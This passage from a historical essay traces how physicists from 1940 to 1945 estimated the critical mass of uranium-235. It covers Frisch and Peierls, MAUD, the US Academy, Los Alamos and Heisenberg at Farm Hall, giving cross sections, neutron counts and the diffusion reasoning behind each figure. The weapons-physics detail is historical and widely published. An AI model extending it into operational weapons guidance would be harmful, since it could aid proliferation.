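In 1979 Peierls said that he and Frisch had had to guess the cross section, and that they had taken Bohr and Wheeler's theory too literally because it seemed to give a fairly clear lead. Reed (2008) also says that they derived the value from scattering theory.

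Mark Chadwick suggests a more specific source. In 1939 Goldstein and his colleagues in Paris measured the total cross section of natural uranium for fast neutrons, which covers every kind of collision, and found 10 to 11 barns. Chadwick says "it seems" this result influenced the choice. The evidence is circumstantial. The number matches and the measurement had been published, but Peierls did not mention it in the interview.

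The two explanations are compatible. Nuclei of uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost the same size, so it is natural to assume that fast neutrons collide with them about equally often. The Paris result then gives about 10 barns for collisions of all kinds in uranium-235. Combining this with the theoretical conclusion that almost every collision causes a fission gives about 10 barns for fission and none for scattering. If Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way, both of their wrong cross sections came from the same mistake of counting as fission what was mostly scattering.

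It was a large mistake, because the Paris group had measured mainly scattering by uranium-238. Uranium-235 also scatters fast neutrons. Reed uses modern average cross-sections of 1.2 barns for fission and 4.6 barns for scattering, so only about one collision in five causes a fission.

Bohr and Wheeler's theory shows how one could miss this. In it, a neutron that enters the nucleus shares its energy among all the particles there, and the excited nucleus later breaks up in one way or another. A nucleus excited by a fast neutron can throw a neutron back out instead of fissioning, and many neutrons are deflected without being absorbed. But because even a slow neutron brings enough energy for fission in uranium-235, one could easily conclude that fission always follows.

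### Was it a reasonable guess?

Physicists and historians still disagree about how Frisch and Peierls reached their figure, and much of the literature is recent. Pearson argues that a fission cross section of 10 barns, though far too high, was not an unreasonable choice at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* is much harsher. It rejects both assumptions as physically wrong, points out that a large scattering cross section was already known, and calls the fission cross section an invention, twenty times larger than the value known in 1940.

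A twentieth of 10 barns is half a barn, close to the 0.4 barns that Merle Tuve's measurement implies. The 0.4 figure was "known" in the sense that a reader could get it by one multiplication from Tuve's figure for natural uranium. Mark Chadwick finds it strange that Frisch and Peierls seem not to have done this, because they took their theory from the Bohr and Wheeler paper that included Tuve's result.

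James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron in 1932, did notice that 10 barns was far above Tuve's value and that the estimated critical mass must therefore be too small. Thirty years later he could still give the page number of the measurement. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because it was much smaller than the area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. Bohr had expected that area to be the upper limit on the cross section for fission by fast neutrons. Slow neutrons can have far larger cross sections, because a slow neutron behaves like a wave much wider than the nucleus, but for fast neutrons the effect is modest.

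James Chadwick had reason to place the cross section between 0.4 and 1.7 barns, a range that includes the modern value of 1.2. Frisch and Peierls could have found all the information he used in print. Their figure of 10 barns would require a nucleus to stop neutrons over a disc nearly two and a half times as wide as itself.

This makes it hard to accept 10 barns as a best estimate, even by the standards of early 1940. It is easier to defend as an optimistic assumption in a quick first calculation meant to show that a possibility deserved experiments. Pearson's defence and the harsher verdict are compatible to that extent, since a competent person without data might make a guess that is physically wrong. But Frisch and Peierls presented the pound as what they expected, not as an optimistic limit.

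Peierls was inconsistent about how large the error was. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, he said that they had overrated the cross section "somewhat" but that the final figure was not far off, because they had also left out the saving from a layer of material that reflects escaping neutrons. This understates the error, since Mark Chadwick says that such a layer cuts the required mass to a little less than half, which is still about thirty times larger than 600 grams. Peierls presumably also wrote a footnote of March 1994 in one reprint of the memorandum, as Frisch had died in 1979. It describes the 10 barns as "a surprising slip" and gives the correct value as about three times lower, which would make the estimated mass about thirty times too small. That correction is still not large enough, because the modern cross section is eight times lower than 10 barns.

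A better reading of the literature would not necessarily have led them to a better answer. With their method, Tuve's 0.4 barns gives the nine tonnes mentioned earlier, which is further from the truth than 600 grams. If they had used the area of the nucleus as their cross section, they would have found about 120 kg, by far the closest of the three. The spread from 600 grams to nine tonnes comes entirely from the choice of cross section, and each of the three choices had some support in the physics of the day.

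Overall, Reed judges the estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. That seems right for the choice of material, the case for fast neutrons and the formula for the critical radius, but it is too generous about the treatment of scattering, which was also part of the analysis. Peierls's 1939 formula included the scattering cross section, and he and Frisch set it to zero.

### Errors in the copies

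Many copies of the memorandum contain mistakes, which matters to anyone checking these numbers. Reed has traced how transcription errors passed from one printing to the next. In his article for the American Nuclear Society, he directs readers to the correct text in Peierls's collected papers, published in 1997.

The copy of the appendix on the Atomic Archive website, where many people now read it, contains some slips that are easy to spot. It gives the speed of a fission neutron as 10^-9 cm per second, but the exponent should be positive. At the printed speed, a neutron would take about 82 years to travel the 2.6 cm to its next collision. The copy also drops the word "known" from the sentence in which Frisch and Peierls admit that the behaviour of uranium-235 with fast neutrons is not known experimentally, so the most important caveat in the appendix no longer makes sense.

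The reprint with the 1994 footnote has the right speed but a different mistake. It gives a mass of 4,700 grams for a sphere 4.2 cm in diameter. A sphere of that diameter has the critical mass, about 600 grams. The 4,700 grams is the mass of a sphere with a radius of 4.2 cm.

In most copies, the summary says that a bomb requires treating "a substantial amount" of uranium, but the museum's copy, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), has "a few hundred pounds". That much natural uranium contains roughly two pounds of uranium-235, so the wording is consistent with the estimate. It would also have made the project sound much more manageable to an official.

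The numbers in the critical-size calculation itself are the same in both copies of the appendix and are consistent with one another. The newest error is in the abstract of the 2026 paper on Frisch's likely path, which gives the mean free path as 2.6 metres. That value would make the critical mass about 600 tonnes.

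## How wrong was the 1940 figure, and how was it corrected by 1945?

The figure of 0.6 kg was too small by a factor of 77. Physicists in Britain found most of that error within little more than a year, partly through Frisch's own measurements, but the rest took longer. Most estimates from 1941 to 1945 fell between 5 kg and 83 kg, on both sides of the true 46 kg. Nobody built a bare critical sphere of uranium until 1951.

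### The first measurements

In April 1940 British scientists formed the MAUD committee to examine the memorandum. James Chadwick, a member, already suspected that 10 barns was far too high, and he soon had his Liverpool laboratory working on the question.

Nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure, so the experimenters used Tuve's 1939 method. They bombarded natural uranium with neutrons they believed were too slow to split uranium-238, then multiplied the measured cross section by about 140 to get the value for pure uranium-235.

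Frisch and his colleague Ernest Titterton tried this in Birmingham before Frisch moved to Liverpool in August 1940. They found 2.3 barns. In a 1945 margin note, James Chadwick called this "the first reasonable measurement, but still very rough".

Correcting the cross section, even roughly, removed nearly all of the error. By the cube rule, lowering it from 10 barns to 2.3 multiplies the mass by 82, which turns 582 grams into 48 kg, almost exactly the right answer. The agreement is accidental, because the remaining errors offset each other. The cross section was still nearly twice the true value, which makes the mass too small, while ignoring scattering and assuming too low a density both make it too large.

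That autumn, James Chadwick, Frisch and others repeated the measurement with the Liverpool cyclotron. They found that the cross section fell as the neutrons got faster, from 2.1 barns at 0.35 million electron volts to 1.5 barns at 0.8 million. The modern values are 1.2 and 1.1. Most fission neutrons start out faster still, so the lower of the two measured values was the better guide to a bomb. In Cambridge, Egon Bretscher used neutrons of about 1.8 million electron volts, which also split uranium-238, so he could show only that the value for uranium-235 was below 2.8 barns. He concluded that a better measurement would require enriched uranium.

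By the end of 1940, direct measurements had replaced a guess of 10 barns with values around two. Those values were still too high, as were most of the wartime measurements that followed. Mark Chadwick collected explanations from present-day experimenters. Some neutrons bounce off the surrounding equipment and are moving more slowly when they reach the uranium than the experimenter assumes, and slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Stray neutrons also add counts to the detector. Both effects raise the measured value, so averaging results from several laboratories would not have removed the error.

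### MAUD's two answers

In the summer of 1941 the committee reported two critical masses, 9 kg as the most likely value and 43 kg as a pessimistic one. Both came from Peierls's 1939 formulas. For the likely case the committee assumed a fission cross section of 2 barns and 3 neutrons per fission, and for the pessimistic case 1.5 barns and 2.5 neutrons.

The committee also put scattering back into the calculation. Experiments on natural uranium gave a total cross section of 7 to 10 barns for neutrons of one million electron volts. About half of that came from collisions that barely deflect the neutron and so matter little for the critical size. Subtracting these left 3.5 to 5 barns for the remaining collisions, including fission. The committee assumed that the value for uranium-235 would be similar, since such cross sections vary little from one element to the next. It used 5 barns for the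 likely case, which is about the modern figure, so this cross section needed no further correction after 1941, unlike the other wrong one in the memorandum.

The estimated critical mass was sensitive to its inputs. Going from the likely to the pessimistic inputs lowers the fission cross section by a quarter, the neutron count by a sixth and the collision cross section by 30%. Together, these modest changes raise the mass almost fivefold.

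Reed attributes the low figure of 9 kg to optimistic parameters. In the formula that Los Alamos used later, correcting only the fission cross section to its modern value raises the mass by a factor of about three, and correcting only the neutron count raises it by a factor of nearly two. The 43 kg estimate is very close to the true value, but partly by luck. Its fission cross section was a fifth too high and its collision cross section almost a third too low, and the effects of these errors on the mass partly cancelled.

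In its general statement, the MAUD Committee (1941) instead described a bomb containing "some 25 lb of active material", or about 11 kg, which is the quantity that *The atomic bomb* (2026), a recent history, reports. This was the amount proposed for a weapon, slightly more than the committee's likely value for the critical mass. The committee admitted "still some uncertainty as to the critical size" but thought its best estimate was very unlikely to be wrong enough to change its conclusions. It also warned that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because even the minimum quantity would take a great deal of time and money. The likely value turned out to be five times too small, but the conclusion that a bomb was practicable still held.

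### The Academy's fiftyfold range

The American estimate that followed was much less precise. In a report dated 6 November 1941, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), led by the physicist Arthur Compton, wrote that the mass could hardly be less than 2 kg or more than 100 kg. The committee attributed this wide range mainly to uncertainty about the cross section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons.

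Unlike the British, Compton's committee did not treat uranium-238's fission threshold as settled. If uranium-238 stops splitting below about one million electron volts, the fissions seen in natural uranium at lower energies all come from uranium-235. On that assumption, the committee got values between 2.4 and 4 barns for uranium-235's fission cross-section and settled on 3. But if there is no sharp threshold, uranium-238 may cause many of those fissions, and the committee could learn little about uranium-235 from the experiments. It could then say only that uranium-235 should split at least as readily as uranium-238. That gave a lower limit of 0.4 barns, and the committee used 0.5.

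For a bare sphere, a cross-section of 3 barns gave a critical mass of 26 kg, and 0.5 barns gave 720 kg. The committee thought the smaller mass more probable, and allowed a further factor of about two for experimental error in each case. Its range of 2 to 100 kg is lower because it expected to surround the uranium with a layer that reflects neutrons. It assumed this layer would halve the critical radius and so cut the mass to an eighth, which gives roughly 3 kg and 90 kg. In reality, a reflecting layer saves only a little more than half the mass. Many later accounts, including the Smyth Report, quote the 2 to 100 kg range without mentioning that it assumes a reflecting layer.

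The Academy's committee calculated a critical mass even for uranium-238, 27 tonnes for a reflected sphere. Its report said that collisions would probably slow the neutrons too much for the reaction to continue, but that this was not certain. Two and a half years after Perrin's paper, the committee had not entirely ruled out an explosion in tons of common uranium.

Compton then asked Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer to study the problem. In February 1942 they estimated the critical mass at 5 kg, about a ninth of the true value and further from it than MAUD's likely figure from the year before. So the estimates did not improve steadily, even while the measurements were improving.

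### Los Alamos and the better theory

During 1942 American laboratories remeasured the fission cross section with better neutron sources. At Berkeley, Owen Chamberlain, Joseph Kennedy and Emilio Segrè found 1.7 barns at 0.43 million electron volts. At the Carnegie Institution, Norman Heydenburg found 1.1 barns at 0.64 million electron volts, exactly the modern value. But physicists distrusted Heydenburg's result because some much faster neutrons had contaminated his beam and split uranium-238 in the sample. In November Oppenheimer wrote to Peierls that he put the cross section at about 2 barns, give or take 0.5. The true value, 1.2 barns, is below that range.

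A group at the University of Wisconsin then produced neutrons of nearly uniform energy and could vary that energy. By April 1943 it had two results, 1.66 barns from one method and 1.22 from another. It also confirmed that uranium-238 has a fission threshold at one million electron volts, which ruled out the Academy's half-barn case. The true value at the energy of the second measurement is 1.13 barns, but the new laboratory at Los Alamos adopted about 1.6. For the second time in a few months, physicists had an accurate measurement but used a worse one, with no way of knowing which was more accurate.

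At the laboratory's first conference, in April 1943, Oppenheimer presented two critical masses calculated from the same inputs. A simple theory gave 200 kg, and a better one gave 60 kg.

The simple theory, elementary diffusion theory, assumes that the neutron density falls to zero exactly at the sphere's surface. That works for very large spheres, but the critical sphere of uranium-235 is only about two collision lengths in radius, and many neutrons are crossing its surface at any moment. In the better theory, the density in effect reaches zero some distance outside the metal, so the critical sphere is smaller. For Oppenheimer's inputs, this divides the radius by 1.4 and the mass by 2.8.

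This correction matters more for smaller spheres. Mark Chadwick put the Academy's 3-barn inputs into the better formula and got 2.6 kg, a tenth of the 26 kg the Academy had calculated for a bare sphere. The Academy's figure was within a factor of two of the truth only because its overestimated cross section, which made the critical mass too low, happened to offset a theory that made it too high.

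He also checked Oppenheimer's arithmetic and found that the listed inputs give 77 kg, not 60. He suggests this may be an example of the careless calculation Oppenheimer was known for. A month before the conference, Richard Tolman, a physicist who reviewed the project's state of knowledge, had estimated the mass at 30 ± 15 kg. Nobody else gave a numerical uncertainty for a critical mass in the Los Alamos documents that Mark Chadwick examined.

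### Better constants, and then the metal itself

Los Alamos had almost no uranium-235, so its physicists had to calculate the critical mass from theory and measurements on tiny samples. The Smyth Report explains that less than a critical mass gives no explosion at all, so they could not run a small trial and scale up the result.

This left them exposed to every change in the constants. In the autumn of 1943 Fermi reported that fission of uranium-235 releases 2.0 neutrons, down from the 2.2 he had found earlier. Because of his reputation, the theorists adopted the new value at once, and Hans Bethe, who led them, recalculated the critical mass as 83 kg. Oppenheimer wrote to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, that even this small change meant 40% more material. The change was in the wrong direction, and by June 1944 a new measurement at Los Alamos gave 2.44 for slow neutrons,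 close to the modern 2.41. The number for fast neutrons is a little higher, at about 2.57.

Measurements of the fission cross section improved in the same year, because the experimenters found a better way to count the neutrons striking their samples. They measured how often the same neutrons knocked protons out of a thin film containing hydrogen, whose cross section they already knew well. This gave a fission cross section of 1.33 barns at one million electron volts, with a stated error of 5%. The modern value is 1.20 barns, so the actual error was about twice that.

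In March 1945 the theorist Robert Serber was using 1.34 barns and 2.4 neutrons per fission. He applied them only to spheres with reflecting layers, but Mark Chadwick calculates that they imply a bare critical mass of 66 kg.

By then the laboratory had begun to receive enough enriched uranium to test directly. Between late 1944 and mid-1945 its physicists measured a series of metal spheres, the first weighing about half a kilogram and the largest 14 to 15 kg. None was critical. The method was to place a neutron source with the sphere and count how many more neutrons came out than the source alone would produce. If k is the sphere's multiplication factor, now including losses through the surface, the neutrons increase by a factor

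M = 1/(1 − k)

The neutron multiplication, M, is 2 at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. As the sphere approaches the critical size, 1/M falls towards zero, so extending a line through several measurements to zero gives an estimate of the critical size before anyone reaches it. This method doesn't require separate values for the fission cross section, the neutron count or the scattering, because the measured multiplication already reflects all three.

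Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* that no wartime report on these spheres gave a bare critical mass. They calculated one from the original counts. Estimates from the small spheres varied widely, while those from the larger spheres were more consistent and more accurate. The overall result is 50.8 ± 2.5 kg, which is 9% too high. The mass was hard to estimate partly because the metal contained only 72% to 81% uranium-235, and each percentage point changes the critical mass by about 1 kg. The wartime physicists also corrected for density with a power of 1.4 instead of the correct 2. Hutchinson and colleagues could not find out why, but they conclude that it made little difference.

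The table lists the estimates for a bare sphere. The last two masses for 1945 are modern reconstructions from wartime data.

| Date | Author | Fission cross section assumed (barns) | Bare critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 10 | 0.6 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, most likely | 2 | 9 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, pessimistic | 1.5 | 43 |
| November 1941 | National Academy, sharp threshold | 3 | 26 |
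| November 1941 | National Academy, no sharp threshold | 0.5 | 720 |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | not known | 5 |
| March 1943 | Tolman | not known | 30 ± 15 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, simple theory | 1.5 | 200 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, better theory | 1.5 | 60 |
| October 1943 | Bethe | 1.6 | 83 |
| March 1945 | Serber's inputs | 1.34 | 66 |
| 1945 | Measurements on metal spheres | none needed | 50.8 ± 2.5 |
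| Today | Modern nuclear data | 1.24 | 46.4 ± 1.7 |

Today's value has an uncertainty of 1.7 kg when calculated from nuclear data alone. The bare sphere that Los Alamos assembled in 1951 determines the mass about ten times more precisely.

### Errors that cancelled

The main inputs to the estimate changed considerably between 1943 and 1945. Oppenheimer's 1943 figure of 60 kg is still close to the 66 kg implied by Serber's 1945 inputs because the errors in the 1943 estimate offset one another.

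The Los Alamos formula gives 55 kg with modern inputs. Changing only the fission cross section to Oppenheimer's 1.5 barns lowers the result to about 36 kg. Changing only the number of neutrons per fission to his 2.2 raises it to about 100 kg, and changing only the collision cross section to his 4 barns raises it to about 64 kg. All the changes together give 77 kg, which he should have reported, but he reported 60 kg, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

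By 1945 the constants were much better, but the calculated critical mass was still 43% too high. About half of the excess came from remaining errors in the constants. The other half came from the formula itself, which gives 55 kg even with accurate constants, compared with 46 kg from a full modern calculation. Measurements on metal spheres were more accurate because they did not rely on the formula.

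Between 1943 and 1945 the estimate hardly moved, but its uncertainty shrank a great deal. Mark Chadwick estimates in retrospect that the uncertainties in the constants allowed a critical mass of 27 to 270 kg in 1943 and 52 to 80 kg in 1945. An outsider who saw only the estimated masses would have had trouble judging this progress.

### How much of the fall was real?

The fall from Perrin's 40 tonnes to the memorandum's 0.6 kg is a factor of about 67,000, or 4.8 orders of magnitude. The true value of 46 kg is about 870 times smaller than 40 tonnes, which is 2.9 orders of magnitude. The remaining 1.9 orders were overshoot, and the 77-fold rise from 0.6 to 46 kg later reversed them:

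40,000 kg ÷ 870 = 46 kg, and 46 kg ÷ 77 = 0.6 kg

On a logarithmic scale, the estimate's later rise reversed about two fifths of its earlier fall. Ratios are the natural measure here because the mass is calculated from products and powers, so a given percentage error in a cross section multiplies the result rather than adding a fixed number of kilograms. In kilograms, the overshoot would look negligible, because the estimate fell by nearly 40 tonnes and later rose by only 45 kg.

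The split has a serious weakness because Perrin's figure was for an oxide of natural uranium, which has no critical mass for fast neutrons. A correct revision of his estimate for that material would have raised it without limit. The 46 kg figure is for a different material, so the 2.9 orders of magnitude measure what physicists gained by changing the material, and they depend on taking 40 tonnes as the starting point.

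If the baseline is instead the roughly 240 kg of uranium-235 in Perrin's oxide, the fall to 0.6 kg is 2.6 orders of magnitude, only 0.7 of which remain after the correction to 46 kg, so overshoot makes up most of the revision. The overshoot is 1.9 orders of magnitude with either baseline, because it depends only on the 0.6 kg and 46 kg figures. Neither baseline is obviously right. Starting from the total mass of oxide compares the quantities of material that people had in mind when they thought about a bomb, while starting from the uranium-235 compares quantities of the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

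### Which ranges contained the truth?

Frisch and Peierls gave no range. To include 46 kg, a range would have had to extend to 77 times their estimate. The published evidence would have justified an even wider one, from 600 grams to the nine tonnes that Tuve's cross section implied. That range includes the true value, but an official could have learned very little from it except that somebody should measure the cross section.

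MAUD's estimates of 9 and 43 kg were both too low, the higher one by only 3 kg. The committee had labelled that higher figure pessimistic, so a reader would reasonably have expected the true value to be smaller. Tolman's range of 15 to 45 kg missed by about 1 kg. Mark Chadwick calls both sets of figures reasonable or rather good, which is fair, since such small misses hardly matter when the central estimates were off by much more.

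The Academy's range of 2 to 100 kg spanned a factor of 50, and it contained the true value, whether that is taken as the bare 46 kg or the roughly 20 kg that a reflected sphere needs. The range was so wide because the committee carried two interpretations of the same experiments through to the end instead of reporting only the one it preferred. Its preferred case alone, with the factor of two for experimental error, would have given roughly 2 to 7 kg for a reflected sphere, far below the actual 20 kg or so. The committee also saw that a decision did not require a narrower range. It argued that the exact size between these limits was not a major issue, because a bigger bomb would do more damage. By the end of 1941, according to the Smyth Report, the critical size was "almost certainly within practical limits".

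The true value lies outside both later ranges, the 1945 estimate of 52 to 80 kg and the 48.3 to 53.3 kg from the metal spheres. If the error bars are one standard deviation, as they usually are, the true value should fall outside them about one time in three, so two misses are not remarkable. But the 52 to 80 kg range reflects uncertainty in the nuclear constants and leaves out the error of about 20% in the formula. Dividing both ends by 1.2 to correct for that error gives roughly 43 to 67 kg, which includes the true value.

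## Did a large estimate hold back Germany, and what did other countries calculate?

Some historians think Germany failed to build a uranium bomb because Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear theorist, mistakenly believed that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235. Almost all the evidence that he believed this comes from one evening in August 1945, three months after Germany's surrender. In February 1942, a report from the German army's review of its uranium research put the mass needed at 10 to 100 kg. That range contains the true value and is close to what British and American committees had estimated a few months earlier. So an overestimate probably did not hold Germany back, although Heisenberg seems never to have worked out a proper figure during the war.

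### The reports of 1939 and 1940

In September 1939, German Army Ordnance, the office in charge of new weapons, asked Heisenberg to explain how uranium could be used as a source of energy. His two-part report, dated 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940, is almost entirely about reactors.

Heisenberg imagined a uranium sphere with a neutron source at its centre and calculated how many neutrons leave the sphere for each one that the source emits. If a thick layer that reflects neutrons surrounds the sphere, the ratio is

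1 / cos(πR / 2Rc)

where R is the radius of the sphere and Rc is the critical radius. The ratio is 1.4 at half the critical radius and 6.4 at nine tenths of it, and it grows without limit as R approaches Rc. Los Alamos later used the same growth to judge how close its metal spheres were to critical. So Heisenberg understood in 1939 what a critical size is, at least for a reactor.

Heisenberg did not apply the formula to pure uranium-235. Meyer and Schwarz (2015) make this calculation in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*. They use the fast-neutron cross section of 6 barns that Heisenberg listed for natural uranium, assume two neutrons per fission and, like Frisch and Peierls, assume that every collision causes a fission. For a sphere with a reflecting layer, they get a critical radius of 3.1 cm and a mass of 2.3 kg. Without the layer, the radius doubles and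 the mass is about 19 kg. Heisenberg could therefore have reached an estimate in kilograms in the winter of 1939, but this does not show that he did.

His remarks on explosives take up about half a page and contain no mathematics. He wrote that only almost pure uranium-235 could explode, and that enriching uranium was the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than existing ones. Walker (2018), in *Bombe oder Reaktor?*, thinks this clearly distinguishes a nuclear explosive from a reactor. Meyer and Schwarz argue that if he required almost pure uranium-235, he must have been thinking of fast neutrons.

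The reason Heisenberg gave for requiring such purity suggests otherwise. He wanted to remove the uranium-238 because it captures neutrons at a certain "resonance" energy. Popp and de Klerk (2023) point out in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that this energy is far below that of the neutrons that drive a bomb. Resonance capture matters in a reactor, where neutrons slow down. Heisenberg was right that a bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235, but he reached that conclusion by reasoning about a reactor.

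In a report of May 1940, a colleague, the young Berlin theorist Paul Müller, came less close to describing a bomb. He concluded that a uranium explosive would need at least 70% more atoms of uranium-235 than of uranium-238, with water to slow the neutrons. That describes a reactor running out of control. It is unclear how far Heisenberg shared Müller's view.

### The army's 10 to 100 kg

The estimate of 10 to 100 kg appears in an anonymous 144-page report that Army Ordnance compiled in February 1942. Meyer and Schwarz agree with Walker that Heisenberg must have been responsible for the figure, whoever wrote the surrounding text. Popp and de Klerk think Kurt Diebner, the physicist who ran the project for the army, most probably wrote the introduction. Both views could be right, since Diebner may have asked Heisenberg for a number, but nobody has produced a document that connects Heisenberg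 with the estimate.

No one has found the calculation behind it either. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) found no work on the physics of an explosive in the report, apart from references to Heisenberg's and Müller's early papers. The technical chapters cover the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but not the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb depends on.

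A rough guess could have produced the range of 10 to 100 kg without any theory of neutron diffusion. Uranium spheres of those masses have radii of 5 and 11 cm, so it would have been enough to suppose that the critical radius was about as long as a fast neutron's path between fissions, and that this path was between 5 and 11 cm.

According to two recollections, Heisenberg also spoke of small amounts. The inventor Manfred von Ardenne wrote in his memoirs that he asked Heisenberg and Otto Hahn how much pure uranium-235 a chain reaction would need, and that they answered a few kilograms. He dated the conversations to 1940, but his guest book shows that Heisenberg visited on 28 November 1941 and Hahn two weeks later. The guest book does not confirm what they said.

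The other recollection concerns a meeting with military leaders and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in Berlin on 4 June 1942. Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg reportedly said about the size of a pineapple. No record from the time survives. Meyer and Schwarz trace the story to an interview Heisenberg gave in the 1960s, and mention a claim that he had already told it in a 1948 letter. Another physicist on the project, Erich Bagge, remembered the comparison as being to a football.

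If Heisenberg meant only the uranium, either a pineapple or a football would fit the army's range fairly well. A uranium sphere 12 cm across, roughly as wide as a pineapple, weighs 17 kg, and one the size of a football weighs about 106 kg. A tonne would make a sphere 46 cm across. The story is weak evidence on its own, because Heisenberg already knew the right answer when he told it.

### Farm Hall

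In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, Hahn and Diebner, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcribers reused the discs, so most of what the scientists said survives only in English translation. On the evening of 6 August the scientists learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

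Heisenberg did not believe it. According to the transcript in *Bomb Apologetics*, which Bernstein and Cassidy published with their comments in 1995, he thought the Americans might have ten tons of enriched uranium but could not have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn, a chemist, was puzzled and asked whether 30 kg would not be enough. Heisenberg said that it would not go off because the mean free path was too long. Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kg was needed and was now saying two tons. Heisenberg replied that it might take 50, 500 or 5,000 kg, and that they did not know the order of magnitude.

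At nine o'clock the BBC gave details that convinced the scientists the news was true. Later that evening Heisenberg and Hahn talked alone. Heisenberg guessed that the Americans might have used 100,000 machines, each separating a milligram of uranium-235 a day, which he estimated would produce about 30 kg a year. Hahn asked whether they would need that much. Heisenberg said he certainly thought so, but added that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. A few minutes later he explained to Hahn how the bomb worked, and estimated that it would need about a ton of uranium-235.

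Hahn's memory of 50 kg is the best evidence that Heisenberg had once considered a smaller figure. Hahn did not know he was being recorded and had no reason to invent the number, and Heisenberg did not dispute it. But the same conversations are also the best evidence that Heisenberg had no calculation to rely on. In one evening he implied that the critical mass was several tons, said he did not know its order of magnitude, accepted 30 kg as a plausible requirement, and then calculated a ton.

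### How the random walk leads to tons

In his calculation for Hahn, Heisenberg started with the size of the explosion he wanted, which required about 10^24 neutrons to split roughly that many nuclei. If every fission releases two neutrons that each cause another fission, the number of neutrons doubles at each step and reaches 10^24 after 80 steps. He then pictured a neutron making 80 flights of about 6 cm each, with a collision after every flight.

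Each collision sends the neutron in a random direction, so its path is a random walk that often doubles back. After 80 flights the neutron is typically only about nine (√80) flight lengths from where it began. Nine times 6 cm is 54 cm, which Heisenberg took as the radius of the lump. He also made an arithmetic slip, because a uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 12.5 tonnes, not one.

He had calculated how large a sphere must be to contain a whole chain of neutrons, from the first to the eightieth generation. A chain reaction does not need a sphere that large. If each fission releases two neutrons, one can escape every time and the reaction will continue, because the other replaces the neutron that caused the fission. So the sphere only has to be large enough for half the neutrons to hit a nucleus before they reach the surface. For that, a neutron has to travel about one flight, however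 many generations follow.

Heisenberg's method also makes the critical mass depend on the size of the explosion, which has no bearing on whether a reaction can sustain itself. If he had stopped at 60 doublings, for an explosion a million times smaller, he would have got a radius of 46 cm and a mass of about 8 tonnes.

More accurate data would have made Heisenberg's estimate worse. A fast neutron in uranium-235 travels 17 cm on average before it causes a fission, almost three times the 6 cm he assumed, and with 17 cm his method gives about 280 tonnes. With a better method, 6 cm would have given a fairly good estimate. Bernstein and Cassidy suggest using this average distance, the mean free path, as a very rough estimate of the critical radius. They calculate that a sphere with a radius of 6 cm has a mass of just 1 kg and call that much too small, but they made an arithmetic error. At the density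 of uranium, such a sphere weighs 17 kg, within a factor of three of the true 46 kg.

### The lecture of 14 August

Eight days after Hiroshima, Heisenberg gave his fellow internees a lecture on the physics of the bomb, and this time he used the right method. He looked for the radius at which the neutrons that escape balance those that fission produces inside. He had used the same theory of neutron diffusion in 1939, but now he applied it to fast neutrons in pure uranium-235.

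Heisenberg did not know the fission cross section, so he assumed a range of 0.5 to 2.5 barns, which includes the modern value of 1.2. For a sphere with a reflecting layer, he calculated critical radii of 6.2 to 13.7 cm. Meyer and Schwarz convert these to masses of 19 to 205 kg, though Heisenberg gave 16 kg for the smaller sphere, apparently because he used a different density. The true mass for a reflected sphere is about 20 kg, near the bottom of his range.

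His formula contains a constant of 6.2 that he did not explain. Meyer and Schwarz show that the other numbers in the lecture imply a constant between 3.0 and 4.8, and masses between about 2 and 97 kg. They suggest that he was recalling, slightly wrongly, a formula he had derived during the war. But he may just as easily have made a mistake while preparing a lecture in a week, so the constant is weak evidence for either explanation.

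The news also helped him, because he now knew that a uranium bomb worked and that an aircraft had carried it. The sphere from his calculation for Hahn would have weighed more than any bomber of the war could carry, by Bernstein and Cassidy's figures. He could produce the correct theory within eight days once he had a reason to, but the lecture is not evidence that he had done so before.

| Date | Occasion | Figure for uranium-235 | Evidence |
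|---|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | Report to Army Ordnance | none | original document |
| November 1941 | Conversation with Ardenne | a few kilograms | Ardenne's memoirs |
| February 1942 | Anonymous army report | 10 to 100 kg | original document, author uncertain |
| June 1942 | Reply to Milch | the size of a pineapple | postwar recollections |
| Before August 1945 | Remarks to Hahn | 50 kg | Hahn's words at Farm Hall |
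| 6 August 1945 | Conversations at Farm Hall | from 30 kg to several tons | secret recording |
| 14 August 1945 | Lecture at Farm Hall | 16 to 205 kg, with a reflecting layer | secret recording |

### What did Heisenberg know during the war?

*The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, recounts that Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American mission that investigated German nuclear research, asserted soon after the war that the Germans had failed because they had not understood the physics. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose later made the fullest case for this view. In a 1999 letter to Nature, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, Rose argued that Heisenberg had calculated the critical mass to be tons, and that the published Farm Hall transcripts had fully demonstrated the mistake.

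The transcripts show only that Heisenberg made the mistake in August 1945. Rose relied on the December 1939 report to show that Heisenberg had believed it throughout the war. In his 1998 book, Rose interpreted the ratio in that report as a balance between the neutrons that escape the sphere and those that fission produces inside it, and argued that Heisenberg wanted the surplus to be large enough for a big explosion. Rose thought Heisenberg then moved to the random walk in 1940.

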